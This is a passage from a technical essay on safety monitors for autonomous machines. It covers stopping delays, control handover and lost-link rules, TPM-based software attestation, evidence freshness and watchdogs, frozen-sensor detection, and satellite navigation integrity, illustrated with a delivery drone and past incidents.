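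In the worst case, the permission ends immediately after a supervision check, and the supervisor notices only at the next one. The system then needs time to calculate and install the stop, and the machine needs time to come to rest. The longest delay is therefore

*D* = *Δ* + *δ* + *T*

where *Δ* is the supervision interval, *δ* the time to install the stop and *T* the stopping time. Heydari Shahna and colleagues prove that the stop is in place within *Δ* + *δ*, and adding *T* gives the time to standstill.

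For the excavator's swing, the interval between checks, *Δ*, is 0.010 seconds, the median time to calculate the stop was 0.142 seconds, and the stopping time, *T*, was at most 2.1 seconds. The total is about 2.25 seconds, and stopping takes 93% of it. Checking every millisecond would save only 0.009 seconds, while checking once a second would add 0.99 seconds.

This total is an estimate because it uses the median calculation time, which half of the calculations exceeded, and a guarantee needs an upper limit. The simulator also paused the excavator during the calculation. A real arm would keep moving, so the program would have to plan the stop from where it expects the arm to be when the calculation ends.

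The same formula applies to the drone. Suppose it flies at 15 metres per second, checks its permission every 0.1 seconds, needs 0.2 seconds to install a stop and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. It stops after 0.1 + 0.2 + 5 = 5.3 seconds and travels 4.5 + 37.5 = 42 metres. If the revocation takes another 0.5 seconds to reach the drone by radio, the distance grows to 49.5 metres. If an operator closes an area when the drone is 30 metres away, revoking its permission cannot keep it out.

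### Handover and conflicting commands

A lease can expire while the machine is still moving. *RegenHarness* (2026), a software framework for robots, describes a lease as "coordination metadata, not a physical emergency stop". The framework requires confirmation that a robot has stopped or entered a safe hold before it passes to a new holder. The reference software does not yet wait for this confirmation. It treats the robot as stopped once the cancel instruction returns, which is wrong for a robot that takes time to slow down.

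A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop for a handover, so the new controls must be set to match the old ones before the switch. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B, a large unmanned aircraft operated by US Customs and Border Protection, crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US accident investigators, the pilot's console froze and he transferred control to the neighbouring one, which a colleague used for the camera. The middle position of one lever on that console locked the camera's iris, but once the console controlled the aircraft, the same position shut off the fuel and the engine stopped. The checklist required the pilot to match the levers first and to have a pilot in each seat, but he was in a hurry and did not use it, according to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*.

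According to the NTSB, the pilot's approval to fly the Predator B required a flight instructor in the control station, and none was there. An authority check that covered this condition would have refused him before the flight. But a check of permissions alone would not have detected the mismatched levers, even with an instructor present. After the crash, engineers proposed blocking the transfer while the levers do not match. The monitor can enforce this every time, whereas a checklist depends on a pilot who may be dealing with an emergency.

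Two operators may also send conflicting orders at once. An older set of MAVLink messages lets a ground station request or release control, and a vehicle can refuse a request with the reason "Already under control". *Multi GCS update* (Davidsastresas, 2026) proposes a less strict arrangement for QGroundControl, in which one primary station has exclusive manual control but secondary stations may still send commands and missions. This prevents two people from steering at once, but designers still need a rule for when a secondary station sends a new mission that contradicts the primary pilot's steering.

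The right to order a stop needs limits too, though they can be looser than the limits on starting a movement. In NavGPT-3, a stop overrides the planner and stays in force until someone clears it. Under such a rule, a false warning can keep a robot from working, which Chepuri and Srivastava count as an attack on the mission even when nobody is in danger. For an aircraft, "stop" may also mean an emergency landing.

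### Authority after a lost link

Designers disagree about what a vehicle may do when its operator stops communicating. Under an expiring lease, the vehicle eventually loses its authority to continue unless it hears from the operator. The argument is that a vehicle out of contact cannot learn that its permission has been withdrawn. NavGPT-3 applies a similar rule inside the robot, where a timeout in the control loop can revoke permission to move without waiting for the planner.

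The alternative is to let the vehicle follow a plan that was already approved. The Predator B had a lost-link profile, a route it would fly by itself until contact returned. The aircraft can't stop in midair, and controllers can keep other traffic away from a route they know in advance. But the NTSB found that the plan could be out of date. One pilot had entered a lost-link altitude at takeoff and not raised it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one. The operator had also changed some profiles without telling air traffic control. If contact never returned, the aircraft would circle until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route.

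Much of the disagreement disappears if the mission and the fallback have separate permissions. Losing contact can end a drone's permission to deliver a parcel, while an earlier approval still covers the fallback, such as returning home. Someone has to give that approval before the link fails and keep it up to date during the flight. Chepuri and Srivastava likewise allow a small set of emergency actions, authorised in advance, for when the gate or network is down. A road vehicle can also stop and wait, as robotaxis do when they need remote confirmation.

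The designer still has to choose how long the vehicle may continue without contact. Suppose a drone's mission lease lasts 30 seconds and the operator's station renews it every 5. The drone can fly through any interruption shorter than 25 seconds. But if the operator revokes the permission just after the link fails, the drone may continue for almost 30 seconds, or 450 metres at 15 metres per second, before it begins to stop. A 5-second lease, renewed every second, cuts this to 75 metres, but the drone would then abandon its delivery whenever contact dropped for 5 seconds. Short leases suit places where an area may close suddenly and the fallback is safe. Over a remote area with poor reception, a longer lease is usually better, because each needless fallback carries a risk.

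### Authorised but unsafe commands

A permission can be genuine and current but still badly written. In one of Chepuri and Srivastava's early tests, the robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the signed mission left out that condition, so the program accepted a return when the battery was not low. After the researchers added the condition, the program rejected the same action. Wu and colleagues similarly state that their permissions do not establish that the order reflects what the person wanted, or that the evidence behind it is true.

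An operator can also approve something physically dangerous. In some of the excavator's test cases, the operator had authorised a hazardous target, and only the separate physical check could reject it. The delivery drone's safety envelope check must apply to the owner's orders as strictly as to anyone else's. Because the drone's own software verifies the signatures, an altered program could accept an order that the original would have rejected, so the monitor also needs attestation.

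## Checking that the software is what it should be

Altered software can report false information about itself. In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) describe a vehicle unit that sends a fingerprint of its own firmware each time it requests priority from a traffic signal. They point out that altered firmware could send the expected fingerprint. The delivery drone's software check therefore has to start from a part that the drone's software cannot change.

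### From power-on to running programs

Engineers call this part a hardware root of trust. On many computers it consists of a security chip, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and start-up code that ordinary programs cannot rewrite. The TPM holds a private signing key and a set of registers. The start-up code loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the operating system's kernel, and the kernel runs the programs.

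With secure boot, each stage checks the next stage's signature and runs its code only if the signature is valid. But a signature stays valid after the software becomes outdated. *Attestation Security*, in the documentation for the open-source attestation system Keylime, warns that secure boot may accept an old bootloader with a known weakness because an authorised vendor once signed it. Withdrawing the vendor's signing key would stop many other machines from starting.

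Measured boot records what the computer loads but does not refuse anything. Before starting the next stage, each stage calculates its hash, a short fingerprint of the code, and writes it to a log. The TPM joins the log entry to the current value of a register and hashes the result:

new value = hash(old value + log entry)

Programs can update the register only in this way, and only a restart clears it. The final value depends on every entry and their order, so if someone later changes an early entry, the log no longer matches the register. The start-up code records the bootloader's hash before the bootloader runs, so the bootloader cannot hide it.

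On Linux, the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues the record after start-up. It hashes files covered by its policy when programs open or run them, and adds the hashes to a second log with its own register. Many small flight controllers have neither a TPM nor Linux, so their designers must find other ways to protect the code that does the measuring.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

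The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, set out a common vocabulary for attestation in 2023 as RFC 9334. In this document, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define three main roles. For the delivery drone, the roles could be as follows:

| Role | Example | Task | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | The drone's main computer and its TPM | Produces signed evidence about its software | The verifier, to keep sensitive details private |
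| Verifier | A server run by the operator | Compares the evidence with a list of approved software | The TPM's manufacturer, and whoever supplies the list |
| Relying party | A separate controller that switches power to the motors | Permits or refuses takeoff | The verifier, and whoever sets the rules for using its verdicts |

The verifier cannot inspect the chip, so it has to trust the manufacturer's assurance that the TPM keeps its key secret. If keys leak from the factory, whoever obtains them can forge evidence. The relying party stores the verifier's public key and accepts only verdicts signed with the matching private key. By default it treats the attester as non-compliant, so a missing verdict counts as a failure, as in the conjunctive gate.

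### One attestation, step by step

Suppose the drone is on its launch pad and the operator wants to send it out.

1. The drone starts up. Its start-up code measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the kernel measures the flight programs as they load.
2. The verifier asks for evidence. It names the registers it wants and includes a random number, which prevents the drone from reusing an old answer.
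3. The TPM signs the register values and the random number. A program on the drone, called the agent, sends the signed values and both logs to the verifier.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the TPM's public key. It then recalculates the register values from the logs and compares them with the signed ones. If they differ, the logs are not the ones that the TPM recorded.
5. The verifier compares each hash in the logs with its list of approved software. If every entry satisfies the policy, it signs a pass.
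6. The drone's computer hands the signed verdict to the motor-power controller, which checks the verifier's signature and permits takeoff.

The verifier does not have to trust the agent, because the agent cannot produce the TPM's signature. The drone's computer also cannot forge the verdict it carries in the last step. Altered software could withhold the evidence or the verdict, but the controller would then refuse takeoff.

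The verifier must also identify the drone it is checking, or it may apply the wrong list. A TPM's identity is unique to the chip but, as Keylime explains, contains nothing about the device the chip is installed in. The operator therefore needs a trustworthy record of which TPM belongs to which drone. A genuine chip from the right manufacturer isn't enough, since other customers' drones may have one too.

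### What a pass means

A pass means the measured files matched the verifier's list when the kernel measured them. This conclusion also depends on the boot log, because an altered kernel could write false entries about the files. The verifier should therefore accept the file log only if the hash of the kernel that produced it is also on the list.

The listed software may still be faulty. If the operator approves a flight program with a navigation bug, every drone in the fleet will pass the check despite the bug. Attestation shows only which version is on the drone, so testing or proof is still needed to establish whether that version is fit to fly.

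Files outside the policy may have changed as well. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* describes an option for listing paths whose hashes the verifier will not try to match. Operators need these exclusions for files that change constantly, such as logs, but each one leaves part of the system unchecked. An operator could also leave out an important file by mistake. For example, a neural network's weights are data, so a policy that covers only programs would not detect a change to the file that determines how the drone steers.

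The file log is a history, and the Keylime project warns that it does not guarantee a file's current state. IMA normally records an unchanged file only once between restarts. If a drone ran an old program before an update and runs it again afterward, the log may not show the second run. Restarting after a security update gives the verifier a fresh log.

Finally, someone may have changed what a program does after it loaded, even though its file on disk still has the approved hash. Pendergrass and McGill (2013) add that a malicious operating system or hardware component can subvert even an application proved free of exploitable flaws. This matters for the fallback controller, because a proof about its code assumes that the computer runs the code as written.

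### Evidence about running code

Pendergrass and McGill worked with the US National Security Agency to develop a way to measure running software periodically. Each measurement collects evidence about the program's state, which a separate decision-maker evaluates. A periodic measurement can find a change that is still present, but it may miss one that comes and goes between measurements.

Control-flow attestation checks the path a program takes through its instructions. The code permits only certain paths. At a branch the program can go one of two ways, and when a function finishes it must return to the place that called it. C-FLAT, a 2016 system by Abera, Asokan, Davi and colleagues, records these steps in a protected part of the processor and combines them into a hash. The verifier then checks whether the hash corresponds to a permitted path. If someone has diverted the program, it will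 usually have taken a path that the original code does not permit.

Recording this evidence slows the program because the recorder has to act at every branch. Later designs moved the recording into dedicated hardware to reduce the delay. Checking the evidence requires a way to tell which paths are legitimate. A program with 30 two-way branches in a row can have more than a billion paths, and loops add more. Even a complete record of the path may not reveal wrong data. If someone changes a coordinate of the geofence, the drone may execute only permitted instructions and still fly to the wrong place.

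A vehicle's program must also finish each step on time. ARI, a system published in 2023 by Wang, Wang, Li and colleagues, produces evidence that a mission ran correctly and on schedule. Nikou and colleagues describe this as attesting the execution, whereas ordinary attestation covers the platform. Measuring everything would slow a real-time control loop too much, so ARI divides the software into compartments and lets developers choose how closely to measure each one. They can reduce the delay by measuring less, but then the evidence covers less of the mission.

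The recorder needs protection from the program it observes. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) sets a design goal that an attacker who takes over the application should be unable to alter the measuring code or forge its reports. The application may interact with the protected part only through a fixed set of valid requests.

For the delivery drone, a reasonable compromise is to attest all the software at launch and reserve the more demanding methods for small, critical parts, such as the monitor and the fallback controller. These parts are simple enough to have relatively few permitted paths.

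### Enforcing the verdict from outside

In Nikou and colleagues' experiment, the software being checked, the verifier and the program that granted requests all ran on the same roadside computer. When the team modified a file covered by the policy, the next measurement detected the change and the system refused the request. They claim only that this setup detects such changes. Someone who had taken over the computer could suppress or ignore the verdict, and the TPM could not prevent this because it protects only the report.

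They propose two remedies. One is to run the verifier on a separate machine, where a compromised roadside computer cannot interfere with its verdict. The other is for the traffic signal's controller to obtain the verdict independently and refuse priority without one. The second gives stronger protection, because with only a separate verifier, the compromised computer might still control the signal and ignore the verdict.

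Data centres already use other machines to isolate a server that fails a software check. In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime detected a policy violation on a server in under a second and signalled the other servers to stop accepting its key. They cut off its protected connections within about three seconds of the violation, without needing the compromised server's cooperation.

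Cutting off a drone in flight would leave the altered computer in control of the aircraft. The motor-power controller can withhold power while the drone is on the ground, but in the air it should hand control to a fallback controller that the altered software cannot reach.

Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar use of a hardware watchdog, a protected timer that restarts a device unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. A vehicle also has to choose when to restart. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026) proposes that the electronic control units in a car attest to one another, and that a unit that fails should reboot at a "safe" time. A compromised unit may wrongly report a healthy one, and delaying the reboot limits the harm, but it also lets a unit that really is compromised keep running until then.

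### False alarms after ordinary updates

An ordinary update changes files, and the verifier cannot distinguish an approved change from tampering until someone updates its list of approved files. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) reports that the resulting false alarms make integrity monitoring unreliable.

Ruffin and colleagues used Keylime to examine the problem in *Towards continuous integrity attestation and its challenges in practice* (2025). According to *PRA-TLS* (2026), their experiments showed that unexpected operating system updates could cause false refusals, where attestation fails although nobody has tampered with the machine. They also found five weaknesses that could cause false permits by letting an attacker avoid detection by IMA.

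*PRA-TLS* reports mitigating these problems by generating policies automatically as the software changes, though the verifier must still monitor the machine continuously over a network. An up-to-date list can prevent alarms about approved updates, but detecting changes that IMA doesn't record also requires better measurement.

Keylime originated in cloud computing, and the study does not give a false alarm rate for vehicles, but the mechanism would be the same. If 200 drones install an update overnight and the operator has not added the new hashes to the verifier's list, all 200 may fail the check in the morning and on every retry.

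The operator can avoid this by adding the new hashes before sending out the update and accepting both versions until every drone has installed it. During this overlap, the old version still passes the check, even if it has a weakness that the update was meant to remove. A short overlap is better for an urgent security fix, even if it grounds a few drones that have not yet received the update.

### UN Regulations 155 and 156

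Two United Nations regulations, in force since January 2021, set rules for vehicle makers in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply them. UN Regulation 155 covers cyber security. Before a manufacturer can get a new type of vehicle approved, it needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cyber security management system. The manufacturer must manage risks during development, production and use, including risks from suppliers. It must also protect the vehicle type against the risks it has identified, test those protections, monitor for attacks on vehicles on the road and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

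UN Regulation 156 requires a similar management system for software updates. The manufacturer must record the software versions of the approved systems and data for checking their integrity, assess whether each update affects safety or the vehicle's approval, and protect updates from tampering. If a wireless update fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. If installing an update while driving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle during installation.

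A verifier could take its list of approved software from the records that Regulation 156 requires. But neither regulation requires a vehicle to attest to a separate verifier before it moves. Both govern the manufacturer's processes and the design of a vehicle type, so a fleet operator who wants to know what software is loaded on a particular car must arrange that check separately.

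## Checking that the evidence is recent enough

Every check relies on evidence that was collected earlier and may have become wrong by the time the monitor uses it. When the delivery drone's monitor decides whether the drone should continue, the position reading may be 0.1 seconds old, the last heartbeat (a short message showing that the radio link works) 1 second old, the attestation result ten minutes old and the map of buildings six months old.

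The freshness bound is the maximum time the designer allows between measuring a piece of evidence and using it in a decision. The decision deadline is the latest time the decision is still useful. A drone can meet the deadline using a position from ten seconds ago, or use a position 0.05 seconds old and still decide too late to stop at a boundary.

### Data that carry an expiry time

One way to enforce a freshness bound is to attach it to the data, as *Safe and Protected* (Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2026) does for self-driving cars. Each kind of data has a period, which sets how often its source must produce it, and an expiry time, which sets how long a given program may rely on it. Because the expiry time can differ between programs, emergency braking can require a newer speed reading than route planning does. A monitor on the car's network checks that every output used unexpired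 inputs, and this checking took less than 1% of the computer's processing capacity.

The age of the data adds up when one program passes results to another. Suppose one program is allowed to estimate a pedestrian's position from a camera frame up to 0.2 seconds old, and the braking program is allowed to use an estimate up to 0.1 seconds old. Both programs can stay within their limits while the car brakes based on a frame from 0.3 seconds ago. The braking program can limit the total age only if the estimate includes the original frame's timestamp as well as its own.

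### Timestamps and challenges

A monitor needs a reliable way to determine how old its evidence is. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force document that defines the attestation roles, compares several methods.

The simplest method is a signed timestamp, which the receiver compares with its own clock. This takes one message, but the two clocks must roughly agree. Suppose they can differ by 0.5 seconds in either direction, and the designer wants to accept evidence up to 2 seconds old. The IETF recommends a threshold that allows for the clock difference, here 2.5 seconds, so that the receiver does not reject good evidence, but the receiver may then accept evidence up to 3 seconds old. If old evidence is the greater danger, the designer should set the threshold at 1.5 seconds, although the receiver will then reject some evidence little more than 1 second old.

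The drone's launch-pad attestation uses challenge and response, in which the sender signs the receiver's random number together with the evidence. The signature must therefore be newer than the challenge, and the receiver can time the exchange on its own clock. This method requires an extra round trip, and the receiver has to store each number it has sent.

A challenge dates the signature but not the measurement. For example, a drone may measure its software at start-up, store the result, and sign it an hour later when a challenge arrives. If the drone also reports how long it held the result, the verifier can calculate an upper limit:

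evidence age ≤ time since the challenge + time the drone held the result

The verifier then has to trust the drone to report the holding time correctly.

A central server can instead broadcast a new number at intervals, and everyone includes the latest number in their evidence. Only the server needs a clock, but someone who delays the broadcasts can make old evidence pass as current. The IETF's *Epoch Markers* (2026), which defines a format for these numbers, was still a draft in July 2026.

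Challenges suit attestation before takeoff, when an extra round trip does little harm. A camera that produces 30 frames a second needs timestamps. A system can also use both methods, with one challenge to measure the difference between two clocks and timestamps from then on.

A wrong timestamp can be dangerous even if the data are new. On 22 May 2021, 54 seconds into its sixth flight on Mars, the Ingenuity helicopter lost one image from its navigation camera. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* explains that every later image arrived with an inaccurate timestamp. The navigation program used the timestamps to predict where features on the ground should appear in each image, and it treated differences between the predicted and actual positions as errors in its estimate of the helicopter's motion. The resulting corrections tilted the helicopter back and forth by more than 20 degrees.

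Ingenuity still landed within about 5 metres of its target. Its designers had built the control system to tolerate timing errors, and the helicopter ignored camera images during the last part of its descent. A limit on image age might not have prevented the problem, because the images were recent but had the wrong timestamps.

### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer detects when evidence has stopped arriving. Each new message restarts the timer, and if the timer runs out, the monitor treats the source as failed. For example, PX4's *Airspeed Validation* describes a check that fails when no new airspeed reading has arrived for more than one second. Spacecraft use a similar timer for commands from Earth.

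The length of the timer is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and responding quickly. If a ground station sends a heartbeat every second and the drone's timer lasts 3.5 seconds, the drone can miss two heartbeats in a row without a false alarm, but it may also fly for up to 3.5 seconds after the link fails before it responds.

The monitor that detects old data can also fail. In March 2020, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to switch the electrical power on their Boeing 787s off and on again at regular intervals, because the aircraft could lose this monitor after 51 days of continuous power (*Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, 2020). If a network switch also failed, both pilots' displays could show misleading airspeed, altitude or attitude as if it were valid. The order covered 196 aircraft registered in the United States.

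A fault like this may have no symptoms until something else fails, so designers should test the age check itself. They can send it an expired message while the aircraft is on the ground and confirm that the check rejects it.

### Frozen sensors

A sensor can freeze and keep sending the same value under new timestamps. Its messages arrive on time, so neither an expiry time nor a watchdog detects the fault. PX4 therefore also rejects airspeed data if the reading has not changed for more than 2 seconds. An older version of PX4's source code, copied on Rust Digger, has one setting for a timeout and another for the number of identical values in a row.

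This works because most real measurements vary slightly, although a sensor with coarse resolution can cause a false alarm. In the forum post *Strange magnetometer surges. MAG #0 fail*, a PX4 user described a magnetometer (a sensor that finds direction from the Earth's magnetic field) whose readings on all three axes occasionally stopped changing for one to three seconds. The autopilot reported the magnetometer as stale.

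A frozen value is harder to notice if the true value is steady. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan in France after water froze in at least two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. The crew did not realise the sensors had failed and let the aircraft stall during a low-speed test, as FlightGlobal reported. According to the investigators' report, which Code7700 quotes, two sensors had stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, values consistent with cruising flight. The two values nearly agreed, so a majority vote could have favoured them over a working third sensor.

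To catch such faults, the monitor can compare the sensor's readings with the vehicle's expected behaviour. PX4's documentation describes a flight in which ice blocked the tube that measures airspeed. The aircraft was pointing downwards with extra throttle, but the measured speed did not increase. A check for this inconsistency rejected the sensor after four seconds. PX4 leaves that check off by default. Its usual comparison with satellite-based speed would have taken over a minute longer, because the autopilot was rescaling the measured airspeed to bring it closer to the satellite-based speed.

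If a frozen position sensor takes four seconds to detect, the delivery drone travels 60 metres at 15 metres per second before the fault is found. A freshness bound of 0.2 seconds gives no protection from this fault.

### A traffic signal with a deadline

Nikou and colleagues examined how evidence age limits a real attestation system. In their experiment, an emergency vehicle approaches a junction and requests a green light. The CARLA driving simulator provides the vehicle and the junction. The vehicle's on-board unit is a real microcontroller, and the roadside unit is a real computer with a TPM, whose software Keylime checks at regular intervals. Each request has four steps:

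1. The vehicle reaches a trigger point at distance *d* from the junction, travelling at speed *v*, and the simulator sends out a signal.
2. The on-board unit replies with its hardware address and a fingerprint of its firmware.
3. The roadside unit looks for both in its list of admitted vehicles. It then obtains the latest attestation result for its own software, with the time of the evidence behind it.
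4. The roadside unit grants or refuses the request, and the simulator changes the light if the answer is yes.

The vehicle reaches the junction after *D* = *d*/*v* seconds, which is the decision deadline. Let *t*ₐ be the time of the evidence, *t*ᵣ the time of the request, *t*<sub>d</sub> the time of the decision and *F* the freshness bound. The gate calculates two margins:

response margin = *D* − (*t*<sub>d</sub> − *t*ᵣ)

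freshness margin = *F* − (*t*<sub>d</sub> − *t*ₐ)

It permits the request only if the integrity checks pass and neither margin is negative. There are four possible outcomes, and each refusal suggests a different remedy:

| Outcome | Reason | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | All requirements met | None needed |
| Deny: integrity | Unknown vehicle unit or altered roadside software | Investigate the device |
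| Deny: stale | Negative freshness margin | Attest more often |
| Deny: late | Fresh evidence, but negative response margin | Speed up the decision or move the trigger point further out |

A gate that reads only the latest pass or fail would permit the request in the stale case.

### How far away the trigger must be

Nikou and colleagues set the freshness bound equal to the deadline, *F* = *D*. Attestation repeats every *T* seconds. The phase *φ* is the fraction of that interval that has passed when the request arrives, from 0 for new evidence to 1 for the oldest. The evidence is therefore *φT* seconds old at the request. If the decision takes *L* seconds, the gate permits the request when

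*φT* + *L* ≤ *d*/*v*

In 50 trials without competing network traffic, the decision took 0.42 seconds on average, and 95% of decisions took no more than about 0.56 seconds. Using *Q* for this 95% value and solving for the distance gives the minimum trigger distance:

*d* = *v*(*Q* + *φT*)

At 110 km/h, or 30.6 metres per second, new evidence requires 30.6 × 0.56 ≈ 17 metres. With evidence two seconds old, the distance is 30.6 × 2.56 ≈ 78 metres. Nikou and colleagues calculated these distances for three speeds:

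| Evidence at the request | 50 km/h | 80 km/h | 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 8 m | 12 m | 17 m |
| 1 second old (halfway through a 2-second interval) | 22 m | 35 m | 48 m |
| 2 seconds old (end of a 2-second interval) | 36 m | 57 m | 78 m |
| 10 seconds old (end of a 10-second interval) | 147 m | 235 m | 323 m |

The team set Keylime to attest every 2 seconds and to allow gaps of up to 10 seconds. They evaluated 60 operating points, which combined four trigger distances from 20 to 150 metres, three speeds and five phases. An operating point counted as feasible if at least 95% of the measured decision times met the requirements. Of the 60, 46 were feasible with a 2-second interval and 24 with a 10-second interval.

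Half of those 24 assume new evidence, which a vehicle would have only if its request arrived just after an attestation. The formula is more realistic for random arrivals. With a trigger 50 metres away, a vehicle at 110 km/h has 1.64 seconds. If the decision takes 0.56 seconds, the evidence can be at most 1.08 seconds old at the time of the request. About 54% of vehicles would meet this limit if attestations were 2 seconds apart, and 11% if they were 10 seconds apart.

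Multiplying every decision time by five, with the interval still at 2 seconds, also made 19 points infeasible, leaving 27 of the 60 feasible. Lengthening the interval from 2 to 10 seconds eliminated slightly more points (22), and an operator can change the interval without replacing any hardware.

These numbers apply to one simulated intersection with one vehicle at a time, moving at constant speed. The team calculated the evidence age from the interval instead of measuring it, because Keylime's timestamps are accurate only to the second. In the seven trials with heavy network traffic, the average decision took 27% longer. A difference this clear would arise by chance only about once in 400 times, so the trials indicate a slowdown, but seven are too few to measure its size. The test network carried ordinary internet traffic instead of vehicle radio messages.

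The distances are probably too short for a real junction, because the deadline *d*/*v* leaves no time for the signal to change or for other traffic to clear. Allowing 3 seconds for this, for example, would add 92 metres at 110 km/h.

### When a late decision looks stale

None of the 60 points failed because of a late decision. The slowest unloaded decision took 0.624 seconds, and the shortest deadline was 0.655 seconds. But the gate could not have reported a late decision anyway, because its freshness bound was no larger than the deadline. Nikou and colleagues' proof takes three lines:

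- A late decision means that *t*<sub>d</sub> − *t*ᵣ > *D*.
- The evidence already existed at the request, so *t*ₐ ≤ *t*ᵣ and therefore *t*<sub>d</sub> − *t*ₐ ≥ *t*<sub>d</sub> − *t*ᵣ.
- If *F* ≤ *D*, then *t*<sub>d</sub> − *t*ₐ > *D* ≥ *F*, so the evidence is also stale.

The gate tests freshness before lateness, so when evidence fails both tests, it reports the refusal as stale. An operator might then attest more often when the real problem is a slow network. Recording the margins on both tests with each refusal would avoid this confusion.

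With a fixed freshness bound, whether the gate can report a decision as late can depend on the vehicle's speed. If the bound is 2 seconds and the trigger is 50 metres away, the deadline at 110 km/h is 1.64 seconds, so the gate can report a late decision as late. At 50 km/h the deadline is 3.6 seconds, and every late decision appears stale. The proof does not apply to evidence that the roadside unit obtains by challenge after the request, because that evidence can be new even if the decision is late.

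### Deriving the bound

Nikou and colleagues describe *F* = *D* as a policy choice, and their results depend heavily on it. This policy gives a bound of 0.65 seconds for a vehicle at 110 km/h with a 20-metre trigger, and 10.8 seconds for one at 50 km/h with a 150-metre trigger. But the chance that someone has altered the roadside computer since its last attestation does not depend on the vehicle's speed. With a fixed bound of 3 seconds and a 2-second interval, all 60 points would have been feasible, because the evidence would never have been more than 2.62 seconds old when the decision was made.

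A better starting point is how quickly the evidence can become wrong. For a quantity that changes gradually, the freshness bound is

*F* = largest tolerable change / fastest rate of change

Suppose the delivery drone's geofence check can tolerate 3 metres of movement since the last position measurement. At 15 metres per second, the bound on the measurement's age is 0.2 seconds. If the decision takes 0.05 seconds and the clocks can differ by 0.01 seconds, a new position must arrive at least every 0.14 seconds. A satellite receiver that updates once a second is too slow by itself, so the drone would need motion sensors to estimate its movement between updates. Slowing to 5 metres per second would raise the bound to 0.6 seconds, so the drone could respond to ageing data by flying more slowly.

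Permissions and software can change instantly, so their rate of change has no upper limit. For these, the designer has to decide how much harm the vehicle could do before the monitor detects the change. If the drone attests its software every 10 seconds, altered software could fly it 150 metres before the next measurement begins. That may be acceptable over empty fields. If people are 50 metres from the route, the drone would reach them in 3.3 seconds, so attestation, the decision and the fallback manoeuvre would all have to fit within that time.

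## Checking that the vehicle knows where it is

A position reading only a twentieth of a second old can still show the delivery drone on the wrong side of a street. The drone cannot measure this error without knowing its true position, so the navigation check relies on the protection level, a calculated bound on the error.

### Accuracy and integrity

Accuracy is the usual size of the position error. Integrity is how far a user can trust the position, including whether the system can warn in time when the position becomes unsafe to use. According to Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), civil aviation tends to define accuracy by the error that 95% of positions stay within, while integrity requirements cover between 99.999% and 99.9999999% of positions. A receiver whose error is below 4 metres 95% of the time could be wrong by 5 metres or 500 metres the other 5% of the time.

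*Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on Stanford University's website, gives the requirements for a satellite-guided landing approach called LPV-200:

| Quantity | Meaning | Value for LPV-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert limit | Largest error the operation can tolerate | 40 m horizontally, 35 m vertically |
| Time to alert | Longest permitted delay between the error becoming too large and the warning | 6 s |
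| Integrity risk | Highest acceptable probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Protection level | Bound that the true error exceeds with no more than the permitted probability | Calculated during the flight |

The same approach has an accuracy requirement of 4 metres vertically for 95% of positions, far inside the 35-metre alert limit. The monitor applies one rule, separately for the horizontal and vertical directions:

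navigate only while protection level < alert limit

Suppose the delivery drone's alert limit is 10 metres. There are four cases:

| True error | Protection level | Monitor's decision | Name of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 6 m | Permits, correctly | Normal operation |
| 2 m | 14 m | Refuses, although the position is good | Unavailable |
| 8 m | 6 m | Permits; the bound is wrong, but the error is tolerable | Misleading information |
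| 12 m | 6 m | Permits, although the error is too large | Hazardously misleading information |

In the last case, a false permit, the drone is 12 metres from where it should be and the monitor does not intervene. The monitor's only inputs during a flight are the protection level and the alert limit, so it cannot distinguish this case from normal operation. Engineers can tell the two apart only in tests that provide an independent record of the true position.

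### How a receiver tests its own measurements

A satellite receiver calculates its distance from each satellite by timing a radio signal. Its own clock is too imprecise for this, since an error of one microsecond changes the distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore has to solve for the clock error as well as its three coordinates, which takes four satellites. However, four distances usually fit some position even if one of them is false.

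With five satellites, the receiver can detect that their measurements are inconsistent. It can't identify the faulty satellite, because any four of the measurements fit some position exactly. With six, it can leave out one satellite at a time and look for five whose measurements are consistent.

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses these spare measurements. *Advanced RAIM* illustrates the idea with two measurements of a single coordinate, each with a normal error of about 1 metre (one standard deviation). One measurement is 0 metres and the other is 10. The best estimate is their average, 5 metres, but the receiver also calculates

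*t* = (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/√2 = 10/√2 ≈ 7.1

Ordinary noise would produce a value this far from zero less than twice in a trillion attempts, so at least one measurement is almost certainly faulty. With real satellites, the advanced form of the method works as follows:

1. The receiver measures its distance from every satellite in view and calculates the position and clock error that fit best.
2. It leaves out one satellite, or a group that could fail together, and calculates the position again. It does this for every fault it has to guard against.
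3. It compares each of these positions with the one from all the satellites. A faulty satellite pulls the full solution away from the solution that excludes it, and a difference above a threshold triggers an alert.
4. It calculates the protection level from the arrangement of the satellites, their expected errors and the assumed probability of each fault.

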